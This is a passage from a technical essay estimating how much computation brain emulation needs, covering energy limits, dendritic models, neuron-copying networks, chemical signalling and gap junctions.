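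The share may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does many things besides naming objects, and activity in a mouse's V1 depends on the animal's movements as well as on what it sees. In one study of monkeys, the image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in spiking in only about half of the V1 neurons recorded. The choice of task also matters, because a program that also locates each object in the picture used 300 times as many FLOP as the classifier, which would raise the figures in every row of the table.

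Carlsmith concludes only that his synapse-based range is probably not far too low. Even that depends on the two invented numbers being roughly right.

### Landauer's principle

Physics limits how much information a machine can erase on the brain's 20 watts. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1, reduces its two possible states to one. The total number of states available to the cell and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain some, which takes an amount of energy that depends on the temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, traces the rule to the same physics that prevents perpetual motion.

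This is Landauer's principle. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

and 20 watts is enough for

$$\frac{20\ \text{joules per second}}{3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules per bit}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second}$$

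Cold weather doesn't raise the limit. The physicist Jess Riedel points out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) that the brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull, so the limit depends on their temperature rather than the air's.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 because he puts the energy per bit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. He probably used a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one, which would make his limit higher than the one above by a factor of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Multiplying kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2 gives 1.29 × 10^-21 joules, and dividing 20 watts by that gives 1.55 × 10^22.

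### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A limit on erased bits is not yet a limit on FLOP/s. To get from one to the other, the argument needs three claims:

1. The brain erases at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
2. Each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit.
3. One FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

The first claim is standard physics and, if anything, generous, because much of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signaling.

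Reversible computing is the main objection to the claim that every useful operation erases a bit. A program that adds 9 and 4 and keeps only the 13 has lost information, since 6 and 7 also make 13. If it also keeps the 9, it can recover the 4, so it has erased nothing. The saved numbers take up more and more memory, but the machine can clear them by copying out the answer and running the calculation backward. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano says the extra work is "not that bad" and most of the difficulty is in designing the hardware. In principle, then, a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing almost no bits.

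The brain's energy use sets only a loose upper limit on its computation. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) assumes the brain uses 10 watts and calculates that it can erase at most 3 × 10^21 bits per second. But a network of 10^11 neurons that each change state ten times a second might need to erase only 10^12 bits per second, if it did everything else reversibly. The limit is three billion times higher than that.

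The claim that one FLOP is enough could also fail. Christiano imagines proteins that multiply a long list of numbers by a large matrix in one step. If the matrix only rotates the list, the original list can be recovered, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for the step. An ordinary computer needs about a million multiplications to rotate a list of 1,000 numbers. A brain full of such proteins could do the equivalent of far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Christiano used the example to show that Landauer's principle alone can't rule this out. Kaplan didn't think such rotations were a helpful example of what a brain might do.

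Both men nevertheless thought it very unlikely that the brain does the equivalent of more than one FLOP per bit it erases. Kaplan notes that neurons make their signals large enough to overcome noise and rely on molecules spreading by diffusion, both of which produce waste heat. To compute reversibly, each neuron would need a highly specialized component in a carefully controlled environment. Carlsmith adds that a typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was more open to the possibility that some nearly reversible processes in the brain contribute to its computation.

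More specific assumptions about how much energy each operation uses reduce the upper limit on the brain's computation. The brain runs mainly on a molecule called ATP, and 20 watts is enough to use about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

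| Assumed cost of one FLOP | Highest FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Erasing 1 bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Erasing 8 bits, by replacing two 8-bit numbers with one | about 10^21 |
| 1 molecule of ATP | 2 × 10^20 |
| 10 molecules of ATP | 2 × 10^19 |
| Erasing about 500 bits, as an efficient digital multiplier does | about 10^19 |

Kaplan called the limit of about 10^22 very reasonable but loose. He thought the true figure was many orders of magnitude lower, and compared the method to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US election at the world's population. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he notes that the best arguments for this hardly depend on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit. They are about how wasteful neurons are.

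The limit also applies only to the computation needed to do what the brain does. A sealed glass of water at room temperature uses no power and computes nothing, yet simulating its molecules would take far more than 10^22 FLOP/s. Simulating the brain's chemistry can likewise take 10^25 FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for level 6, without violating any physical law. The energy argument suggests that most of that computation would go into reproducing details the brain's tasks don't depend on, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to reproduce them.

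### Counting messages

Brains and computers both spend much of their time and energy moving data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues that the brain's communication is easier to measure than its computation, because spikes carry most of the long-distance messages. It measures this communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used in a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test builds a huge random network of points joined by links, picks a starting point, and visits its neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on. The score is the number of links followed per second.

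A brain can't run the test, but AI Impacts treats neurons as points, synapses as links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed:

$$(1.8\ \text{to}\ 3.2) \times 10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times (0.1\ \text{to}\ 2)\ \text{spikes per second} = (0.18\ \text{to}\ 6.4) \times 10^{14}\ \text{TEPS}$$

AI Impacts then compared TEPS with FLOP/s in eight supercomputers and found a median of about 530 FLOP per link followed. If the brain has the same ratio, its TEPS correspond to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

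AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have the same ratio of computation to communication as computers, and there is little reason to expect it. Engineers change the balance between the two as prices and uses change. Christiano notes that older general-purpose processors did less computation per unit of communication than the chips now used for AI, so a ratio taken from them would give a very low estimate of the brain's computation. The networks also differ, since a point in the supercomputer test has about 32 links on average and a neuron has thousands.

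Christiano's own version compares the brain with a single chip, the V100. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can arrive in any of 1,000 slots and so carries about 10 bits. From this and the total length of the brain's wiring, he estimated 10^11 bytes per second of traffic between nearby neurons and 10^9 across the brain. The V100 moves more data at both distances. He argued that someone who knew nothing else about the brain and the chip should guess that the brain's computing power is no greater than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s.

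People do know other things about them, though. The last column below multiplies the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s by the ratio of the brain's figure to the chip's.

| Basis of comparison | V100 | Brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance traffic, bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power, watts | 300 | 20 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance traffic, bytes per second | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^13 |
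| Memory, bytes | 3 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The answers differ by a factor of up to ten million, depending on the comparison. Moravec used the memory comparison in 1998 to support his retina estimate. Computers of the time tended to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so 10^14 synapses at one byte each implied 10^14 instructions per second, which matched that estimate. One of NVIDIA's Rubin chips does about 14,000 operations per second at 16-bit precision for each byte of its memory, and that ratio would give the brain more than 10^18 operations per second.

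### What the other routes add

AI Impacts' estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, as Carlsmith's does, so it is not an independent check on the synapse count. It allows 530 FLOP for each synaptic event, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. If the firing rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor. Christiano's comparison also uses the firing rate, but not the number of synapses.

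The retina and visual cortex estimates are more independent. They start from the computation needed to do a task, either measured or guessed, and depend on the number of synapses only if someone uses it to scale them up. The energy limit doesn't depend on synapses or firing rates. It shares only one input with Carlsmith's synapse count, the brain's energy supply, which helped him choose his firing rates.

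Together, these methods make it unlikely that matching the brain at its tasks takes more than about 10^22 FLOP/s. Like the synapse count, they don't set a minimum, so a wide range below that remains possible. The estimate based on retinal networks, which try to predict what individual neurons do, is as high as 10^20 FLOP/s, and only the stricter assumptions about energy rule it out.

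## Deciding how much of each neuron to model

Carlsmith assigned each neuron between 100 and a million FLOP/s. A deep network that copies one rat neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 for a hundred billion neurons. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that this much would be necessary. The extra computation reproduces the effects of the dendrites, the branches along which a cortical neuron receives its inputs. These branches have their own voltages and change the sum of the inputs before it reaches the cell body. A point neuron model leaves this out and adds up the inputs as if they all arrived at the same spot.

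### What a dendrite can do

Even a dendrite without special channels doesn't simply add its inputs. The current through an excitatory synapse gets smaller as the local voltage rises, so two neighboring synapses have less than twice the effect of one. The combined effect of two synapses on separate branches is closer to the sum of their individual effects.

NMDA receptors have the opposite effect. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex have two kinds of receptor for the same transmitter. AMPA receptors let current through for a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay open for tens of milliseconds, but at rest a magnesium ion plugs most of their channels, and only a higher voltage drives it out. A standard formula gives the unplugged fraction at a voltage of V millivolts:

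$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28\,e^{-0.08V}}$$

About 1 percent of the channels are unplugged at −70 millivolts, 13 percent at −40 and 42 percent at −20. The current at −40 is more than five times the current at −70, even though the force on each charged atom is weaker. A synapse therefore has a much larger effect if its neighbors have just been active. When enough neighboring synapses are active together, the current raises the voltage, which unplugs more channels, and the branch produces a local spike that may never reach the axon. Other dendritic spikes depend on sodium or calcium channels. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

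A simple way to include this is to treat each branch as a unit that adds up its own inputs, applies a curve to the total and passes the result to the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* traces this two-layer model to work by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel in 2003. Their two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed model neuron's output, compared with 82 percent for a single-layer network.

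Branches like these may take little extra computation. Carlsmith gives an example from Dario Amodei of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, where each addition takes one FLOP and each curve takes ten. Simulating it as a point neuron takes 1,010 FLOP per step, and adding ten branches raises that to 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more branching units than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold.

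That limit applies to a program that updates every synapse at every step. In an event-driven program, 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second together need an average of one addition per millisecond. If the neuron has 100 branches and the program updates all of them every millisecond, the total rises from 11 FLOP to 1,111. Modeling dendrites therefore causes the largest proportional increase in the estimates that would otherwise be lowest, including Carlsmith's.

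### Calcium spikes in human dendrites

A point neuron can't compute "one or the other, but not both", a function called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose it has two inputs with weights w_1 and w_2 and responds when the total exceeds a threshold θ. It has to respond to each input alone and stay silent when both arrive:

$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The threshold can't be negative, or the neuron would fire even without input. The first two conditions then make w_1 + w_2 greater than θ, which contradicts the third. An artificial network needs an extra layer of units to solve the problem.

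Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that a single human dendrite might compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The dendrites produced unusual calcium spikes, which were largest when an input just reached the threshold and smaller when the input was stronger. If each of two inputs is just enough to reach the threshold, either one alone produces a large spike, and both together produce a small one. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes this study as one of the first two to record from the dendrites of human cortical neurons with patch electrodes, which seal onto the cell's membrane. According to *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*, the tissue came from epilepsy patients, and the same signals appeared in tissue from tumor patients.

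The recordings established the shape of the response, but Gidon and colleagues showed the XOR operation itself in a computer model based on them, so it remains open whether a working human brain uses dendrites this way. A later modeling study, *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, ties the effect to the calcium channels. Activating more synapses made the dendrite's response rise and then fall, but without the channels its voltage rose until it leveled off.

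The finding is better evidence against the point neuron model than it is evidence that simulation needs a lot of computation. Computing a curve that rises and falls takes about as many operations as computing one that only rises, so a program could give every branch such a curve within the ten FLOP that Carlsmith's example allows.

### A deep network that copies one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They started with a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat's cortex. The model had 12 kinds of ion channel and 1,278 input sites, one excitatory and one inhibitory on each segment of dendrite. They fed it random input spikes and recorded its voltage and its output spikes, which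 came about once a second. They then trained a network to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the input spikes alone.

Networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next failed, however deep or wide they were. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same set of filters along the input's recent history, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. The final version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron and raised the input rate so that it still fired as often, one hidden layer was enough.

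| Neuron copied | Network that worked | Input history, milliseconds | Spike score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 80 | 0.997 |
| Rat layer 5, no NMDA receptors | One hidden layer, 128 units | 43 | 0.9913 |
| Rat layer 5, complete | Seven layers, 128 channels each | 153 | 0.9911 |

The seven-layer network also accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage at the cell body, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. It is that large because it has to combine many branches. A network with only four hidden units could copy a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses on it. One of those units responded more strongly when the synapses fired in order from the tip of the branch inward, and a point neuron with equal weights can't detect that order.

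The spike score is less impressive than it looks. It is the chance that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. The neuron fires only about once a second. To turn the probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, which produces about two false spikes per second. Many of these are probably near misses, since a prediction one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But a network of such copies would not reproduce the original network's spikes exactly.

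### From one neuron to the whole brain

Carlsmith worked out the network's computing needs by counting its multiplications. He assumed that every filter covers 35 milliseconds:

$$\underbrace{1278 \times 35 \times 128}_{\text{first layer}} + \underbrace{6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128}_{\text{other six layers}} \approx 9.2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{per millisecond}$$

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21.

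This number may be too high. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are tiny granule cells that would hardly need a seven-layer network. Counting the cortex alone reduces the total to 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and many cortical neurons are smaller than this one.

Another problem is that, by this calculation, NMDA receptors would add little to the computation a neuron requires. The network for the neuron without them has only one hidden layer, but each of that layer's 128 units still takes 1,278 inputs over 43 milliseconds. That requires 7 million multiplications per millisecond, or 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which is almost as much as the seven-layer network.

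Most of those multiplications are by zero, because most inputs are silent in any given millisecond. Together, the inputs delivered at most about 16,000 spikes per second. If the program does arithmetic in the first layer only when a spike arrives, the shallow network needs around 10^8 FLOP/s. The deep network still needs 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s, nearly all of it in the later layers. Including NMDA receptors then increases the computation nearly a hundredfold.

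The network may even need more arithmetic than the detailed model it copies. The detailed model has about 640 segments of dendrite, which would take about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s at the Hodgkin-Huxley rate of 1.2 million FLOP/s each. The extra channels and shorter time steps would raise that, perhaps tenfold or more, but it would probably stay near the network's figure. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, but they compared running times rather than amounts of arithmetic, and graphics chips are very good at the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use.

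Beniaguev and colleagues call the network's size an upper bound. They had tried only two kinds of architecture, expected others to find smaller networks, and released their data so that people could search for them.

### A much smaller copy

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same data and built more of what is known about neurons into the design. The earlier network has no memory, so it has to reread the last 153 milliseconds of input at every step. Theirs keeps about 20 memory values that fade at different rates. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that decays over 5 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer takes in the traces and the current memory values and proposes a change Δm to each value m:

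$$m(t) = \kappa\, m(t-\Delta t) + \lambda\,(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here τ sets how long a memory value lasts, and λ sets how strongly new input affects it. A weighted sum of the memory values gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

This model matched the earlier network's spike score with 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of about 10 million. A second version first adds up the inputs along each of 45 branches, and it needed only 8,104. The smallest version to reach the score had 5,329. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, which gives these costs:

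| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s | Cortex only, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | About 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^18 |
| The same, with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Smallest with branches | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^17 |

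A better design reduced the estimate about a thousandfold without changing the neuron being modeled or the required accuracy. Roughly half the parameters in the branched version are synaptic weights, which a program could use only when spikes arrive. That could cut the remaining computation by about half, to near the 6 × 10^6 FLOP/s that a five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs in the 2025 report's more complex scenario. Nobody has shown that 5,329 parameters is the minimum.

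The results also suggest which features matter. Accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues used fewer than about ten memory values or removed the hidden layer. Simply adding the inputs within a branch did not reduce accuracy, provided the model grouped synapses that are neighbors on the real dendrite. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data scored 0.912, too low to count as a copy of this cell at millisecond precision. The smallest adequate copy found so far needs about 10^7 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's high setting for a neuron.

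Human neurons may need more computation than rat neurons. The 2025 review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a comparison in which networks of the same size were trained to copy rat and human cells from layers 2 and 3. At every network depth, the copies of the human cells were less accurate. The review attributes this to the human cells' larger, more complex dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. Turning the difference in accuracy into a multiplier would be risky, because the comparison uses the same kind of network that overstated the computation needed for a rat neuron a thousandfold.

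### Training the detailed model itself

Detailed models are also hard to fit because nobody has measured most of their settings. A modeler with a thousand unknown channel densities has to find values that make the simulated voltage match a recording. Changing them one at a time takes a thousand runs just to learn which direction to move each one. A differentiable simulator tracks how each step of the calculation depends on every setting, so it can find all thousand directions with roughly as much computation as a few runs.

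Jaxley, a simulator that Michael Deistler and colleagues published in 2025, computes gradients for compartment models with Hodgkin-Huxley channels and runs on graphics chips. They used it to fit single neurons to recordings and to train a network of detailed neurons, with 100,000 adjustable settings, on an image-recognition task. In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), Beniaguev got gradients indirectly, by using a differentiable deep network in place of the detailed neuron. This let him work out where on the dendrites to put synapses so that the cell would compute XOR.

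Both methods help modelers find out how little computation a brain model could need, though neither reduces the computation needed to run a finished model. A modeler can remove a type of channel, retrain the remaining settings and see whether the model recovers. Without retraining, a failure might only mean that the old settings no longer suit the simpler model.

### Different settings, same rhythm

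The settings for synapse strengths and cell properties may not have to be exact. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach produces the rhythms that drive its muscles. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, each with a different combination of these settings. Carlsmith reports that very different combinations produced very similar rhythms.

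This is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate settings from scans, because a model can get the rhythm right without the exact value of every channel density. It also suggests that a circuit's behavior can be simpler than its parts, and Carlsmith thinks a program might produce these rhythms without simulating neurons.

A modeler can't necessarily choose each setting separately or use averages, because the settings can vary widely but have to vary together. Suppose a rhythm is correct only when two channel densities multiply to 12. An animal with densities of 2 and 6 and another with 6 and 2 both have the correct rhythm. Their average densities are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a model that uses the averages produces the wrong rhythm.

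The result also doesn't show that the channels are unnecessary, because Prinz and colleagues varied the amount of each ingredient without replacing the cells with point neurons. And two circuits that match in one condition may differ in another. Marder told Carlsmith that the circuit's biological mechanisms serve partly to keep it working smoothly as it switches between modes, which most computational models can't reproduce. An emulation would have to reproduce those changes too, since a person also has to go from resting to running, or from calm to alarm.

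### One neuron or a whole network

Beniaguev and Spieler studied what it takes to reproduce one neuron's output, while Prinz and Marder studied what keeps a circuit working. Keeping a circuit working can require more or less detail per neuron than reproducing each neuron's output.

A simulated circuit may still work if its neurons are poor copies of real ones. Carlsmith mentions a locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions. Its dendrites and cell body seem to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a program could do directly. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed model of a layer 5 neuron to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes, and it did about as well as a perceptron, a simple threshold unit. If sorting patterns were all the cell did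 in the brain, most of its complexity would not need to be modeled. Neurons may also be easier to model with real inputs than with the random ones in Beniaguev's data. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a simulated neuron inputs that resembled those in a living brain, and predicted its voltage with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one curve to the total.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing more directly what the complexity is for by teaching a cortical neuron to recognize handwritten digits, as a seven-layer network can. Paul Christiano was very skeptical that this would work. Carlsmith adds that something isn't a powerful computer just because predicting it takes one, and gives the example of using a supercomputer to predict a hurricane.

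On the other hand, accurate models of individual neurons may still form an inaccurate network. Suppose each round of activity in a group of neurons triggers another round 90 percent as large. The total activity is then ten times the input, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If every model neuron responds 2 percent too strongly, the 90 percent becomes 91.8 percent and the total rises to 12.2 times the input, which is 22 percent too high. Random errors would partly cancel, but these don't because they are all in the same direction.

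A network model shouldn't be judged by whether it matches every spike. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulation, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. The roadmap proposes simplifying a detailed circuit until its behavior changes, which is a better test as long as the modeler retrains the circuit after each step and tries it under changing conditions. If the circuit still does its job with point neurons, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s remains plausible for the brain's tasks. If it needs branches as complex as those in Spieler's model, the cortex alone would take 10^17 FLOP/s or more.

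## Deciding whether chemistry, glia and molecules must be included

Every neuron model described so far takes in spikes through synapses and puts out spikes. Real neurons also pass current directly into their neighbors, create weak electric fields, and release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. They are surrounded by glia, some of which also send signals. Inside each cell, proteins change state and genes switch on and off. By the roadmap's estimates, including this chemistry takes at least 10^25 FLOP/s, ten billion times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

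A modeler can ask three questions about each process:

1. Does it change behavior?
2. How fast does it act?
3. Can a few variables summarize its effect?

The answer to the first question determines whether the process belongs in the model, and the answers to the other two determine how much computation the process takes. For example, a fever changes how people think. Although body temperature reflects the motion of every molecule in the body, a model can represent it with one number that changes over minutes.

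Carlsmith distinguishes how long a signal takes to start, arrive and have an effect from how long the effect lasts. A gene may take an hour to change a cell and still depend on exactly when spikes arrived, in which case the program has to follow the gene's inputs at full speed.

Carlsmith's best guess was that none of these processes adds much to the computation. He relied mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and he admitted that they might do so because of outdated assumptions or limited instruments. This is weak evidence for leaving the processes out, so it helps to consider each one separately.

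### Signals that bypass the wiring

The clearest test of what a wiring diagram leaves out comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons and a complete connectome. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with a brief pulse of light and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. About 6 percent passed their strict test for a reliable response.

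Randi and colleagues compared the results with a model built from the connectome. The model based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on gene expression. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs the model's R² was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. When they let the strengths and signs take whatever values fitted best, without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

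They then repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release peptides (small protein-like molecules) and some other chemicals outside synapses. The connectome predicted the mutants' responses better than the normal worms' responses, though still poorly. Missing chemical signals therefore explain part of the mismatch. The model's assumptions about timing and other properties may explain some of the rest.

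The neuron RID illustrates the chemical part. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not react. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. In a wider search, Randi and colleagues found 53 neuron pairs that responded in normal worms but not in mutants. These signals traveled about as fast as the others, some in under a second.

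Researchers can also predict where peptides might carry signals. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines gene expression, anatomy and biochemical tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The network is dense and has no single center, and several of its hubs are little-studied neurons. It shows which neurons could respond to which others, so a modeler would still need to measure how strong each signal is and when the worm uses it.

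Peptide signaling may be slower in a human brain than in a worm's. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance, so a peptide that covers 10 micrometers in a fifth of a second needs about half an hour to cover a millimeter. Randi and colleagues note that such signaling may suit the worm because it is so small. But a human neuron with a long, branching axon can release peptides close to many distant cells. Release also seems rare. Carlsmith cites an estimate that one nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of peptide.

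The worm study also provides evidence on whether a few variables can summarize these signals. For each responding pair, Randi and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's. A simulation built from these curves predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome model did. The simulation contains no peptides, but the curves include their effects. However, the curves for many pairs varied between trials and animals, presumably because the worms' internal state varied, so a fixed set of curves would not be enough for an emulation. The worms were also immobilized, and even when free the strain moves at less than a fifth of the normal speed. The study therefore shows that chemical signals change neural activity, but not how they affect normal behavior.

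Neuromodulators affect human behavior. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, cites caffeine, which blocks the modulator adenosine, and Parkinson's disease, in which a shortage of dopamine impairs movement. A model of a person that left out neuromodulation would probably fail any demanding standard. Zanichelli and colleagues observe that most brain models do leave it out.

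### Why the same chemicals can cost 10^15 or 10^25 FLOP/s

A simple program can store one concentration M for each modulator near each neuron. Nearby spikes s raise it, and it fades with a time constant τ:

$$M(t+\Delta t) = M(t) + \Delta t\left(a\,s(t) - \frac{M(t)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here a is the amount that each spike adds. The program then raises or lowers the neuron's threshold in proportion to M. Each update takes about ten operations, and ten updates a second are enough for a chemical that acts over a second or more. The table compares this with the roadmap's metabolite level.

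| | One value per neuron | Roadmap's metabolite level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 10^11 neurons | 10^16 compartments | 10^5 |
| Chemicals in each place | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Updates per second | 10 | 10^4 | 10^3 |
| FLOP per update | 10 | 10^3 | 10^2 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^15 | 10^25 | 10^10 |

The gap between the two versions comes from how finely the program divides the brain, how often it updates each value and how complicated each update is. Both versions track a hundred chemicals, and adding more would matter little, since tripling the number would only triple the total computation. Sandberg and Bostrom reported more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected researchers to find about 50 more transmitters.

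Diffusion links the first two. Suppose a program divides the brain into cubes of width h and lets chemicals flow between neighboring cubes. With the simplest method, the calculation becomes unstable unless

$$\Delta t \le \frac{h^2}{6D}$$

where D is the diffusion rate, roughly 300 square micrometers per second for a small molecule such as dopamine in brain tissue. Halving the width gives eight times as many cubes and requires four times as many steps, so the computation increases 32-fold. For 100 chemicals at ten operations per update, a brain of 1.4 liters would need:

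| Width of cube, micrometers | Cubes | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 × 10^9 | 0.2 | 3 × 10^11 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 5 | 8 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 18 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1,800 | 3 × 10^21 |

Dividing the brain into cubes 20 micrometers wide gives about as many cubes as neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single synaptic release was detectable up to 20 micrometers away, with a half-life of about a tenth of a second, so one value per neuron may be about right for dopamine. Better numerical methods could allow longer time steps at finer scales, but they wouldn't reduce the number of cubes.

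The version that needs less computation fails if the important chemistry is fast, local and nonlinear. Suppose an enzyme switches on when the concentration of some molecule exceeds 3. If one compartment in ten has a concentration of 10 and the rest have none, the average is 1. A model that stores only the average leaves the enzyme off everywhere, while in the real cell it is on in a tenth of the compartments. If the response were proportional to the concentration, the average would give the right total. A second variable for the fraction of compartments above the threshold might be enough to correct the error, unless it matters which compartments they are. It often does at synapses, because strengthening the wrong connections would store the wrong information.

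### Gap junctions and electric fields

Some neurons connect through gap junctions, channels that let current flow from one cell into another. Carlsmith describes a 2013 study in which Stuart Trenholm and colleagues examined motion-sensitive cells in the mouse retina. A network of cells linked by gap junctions registered the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed. Unconnected cells that responded after a fixed delay would place a fast object too far back. This could affect behavior, since an animal has to know where a moving object is.

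Gap junctions are fast, passing signals in a fraction of a millisecond, and simple to describe. The current is usually close to

$$I = g\,(V_1 - V_2)$$

where g is the junction's conductance and the two voltages belong to the connected cells. The difficulty is that this current flows all the time, so an event-driven program can't wait for a spike. With one-millisecond steps, a gap junction needs updating a thousand times as often as a chemical synapse that receives one spike a second. Suppose each neuron had ten gap junctions, each shared with another cell. At four operations per step, the brain's 5 × 10^11 junctions would take 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's central figure for everything. The true number is uncertain, but chemical synapses are far more common. Stephen Larson also warned Carlsmith that gap junctions can contribute to nearly chaotic activity in a network, which would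 make small errors in g more serious.

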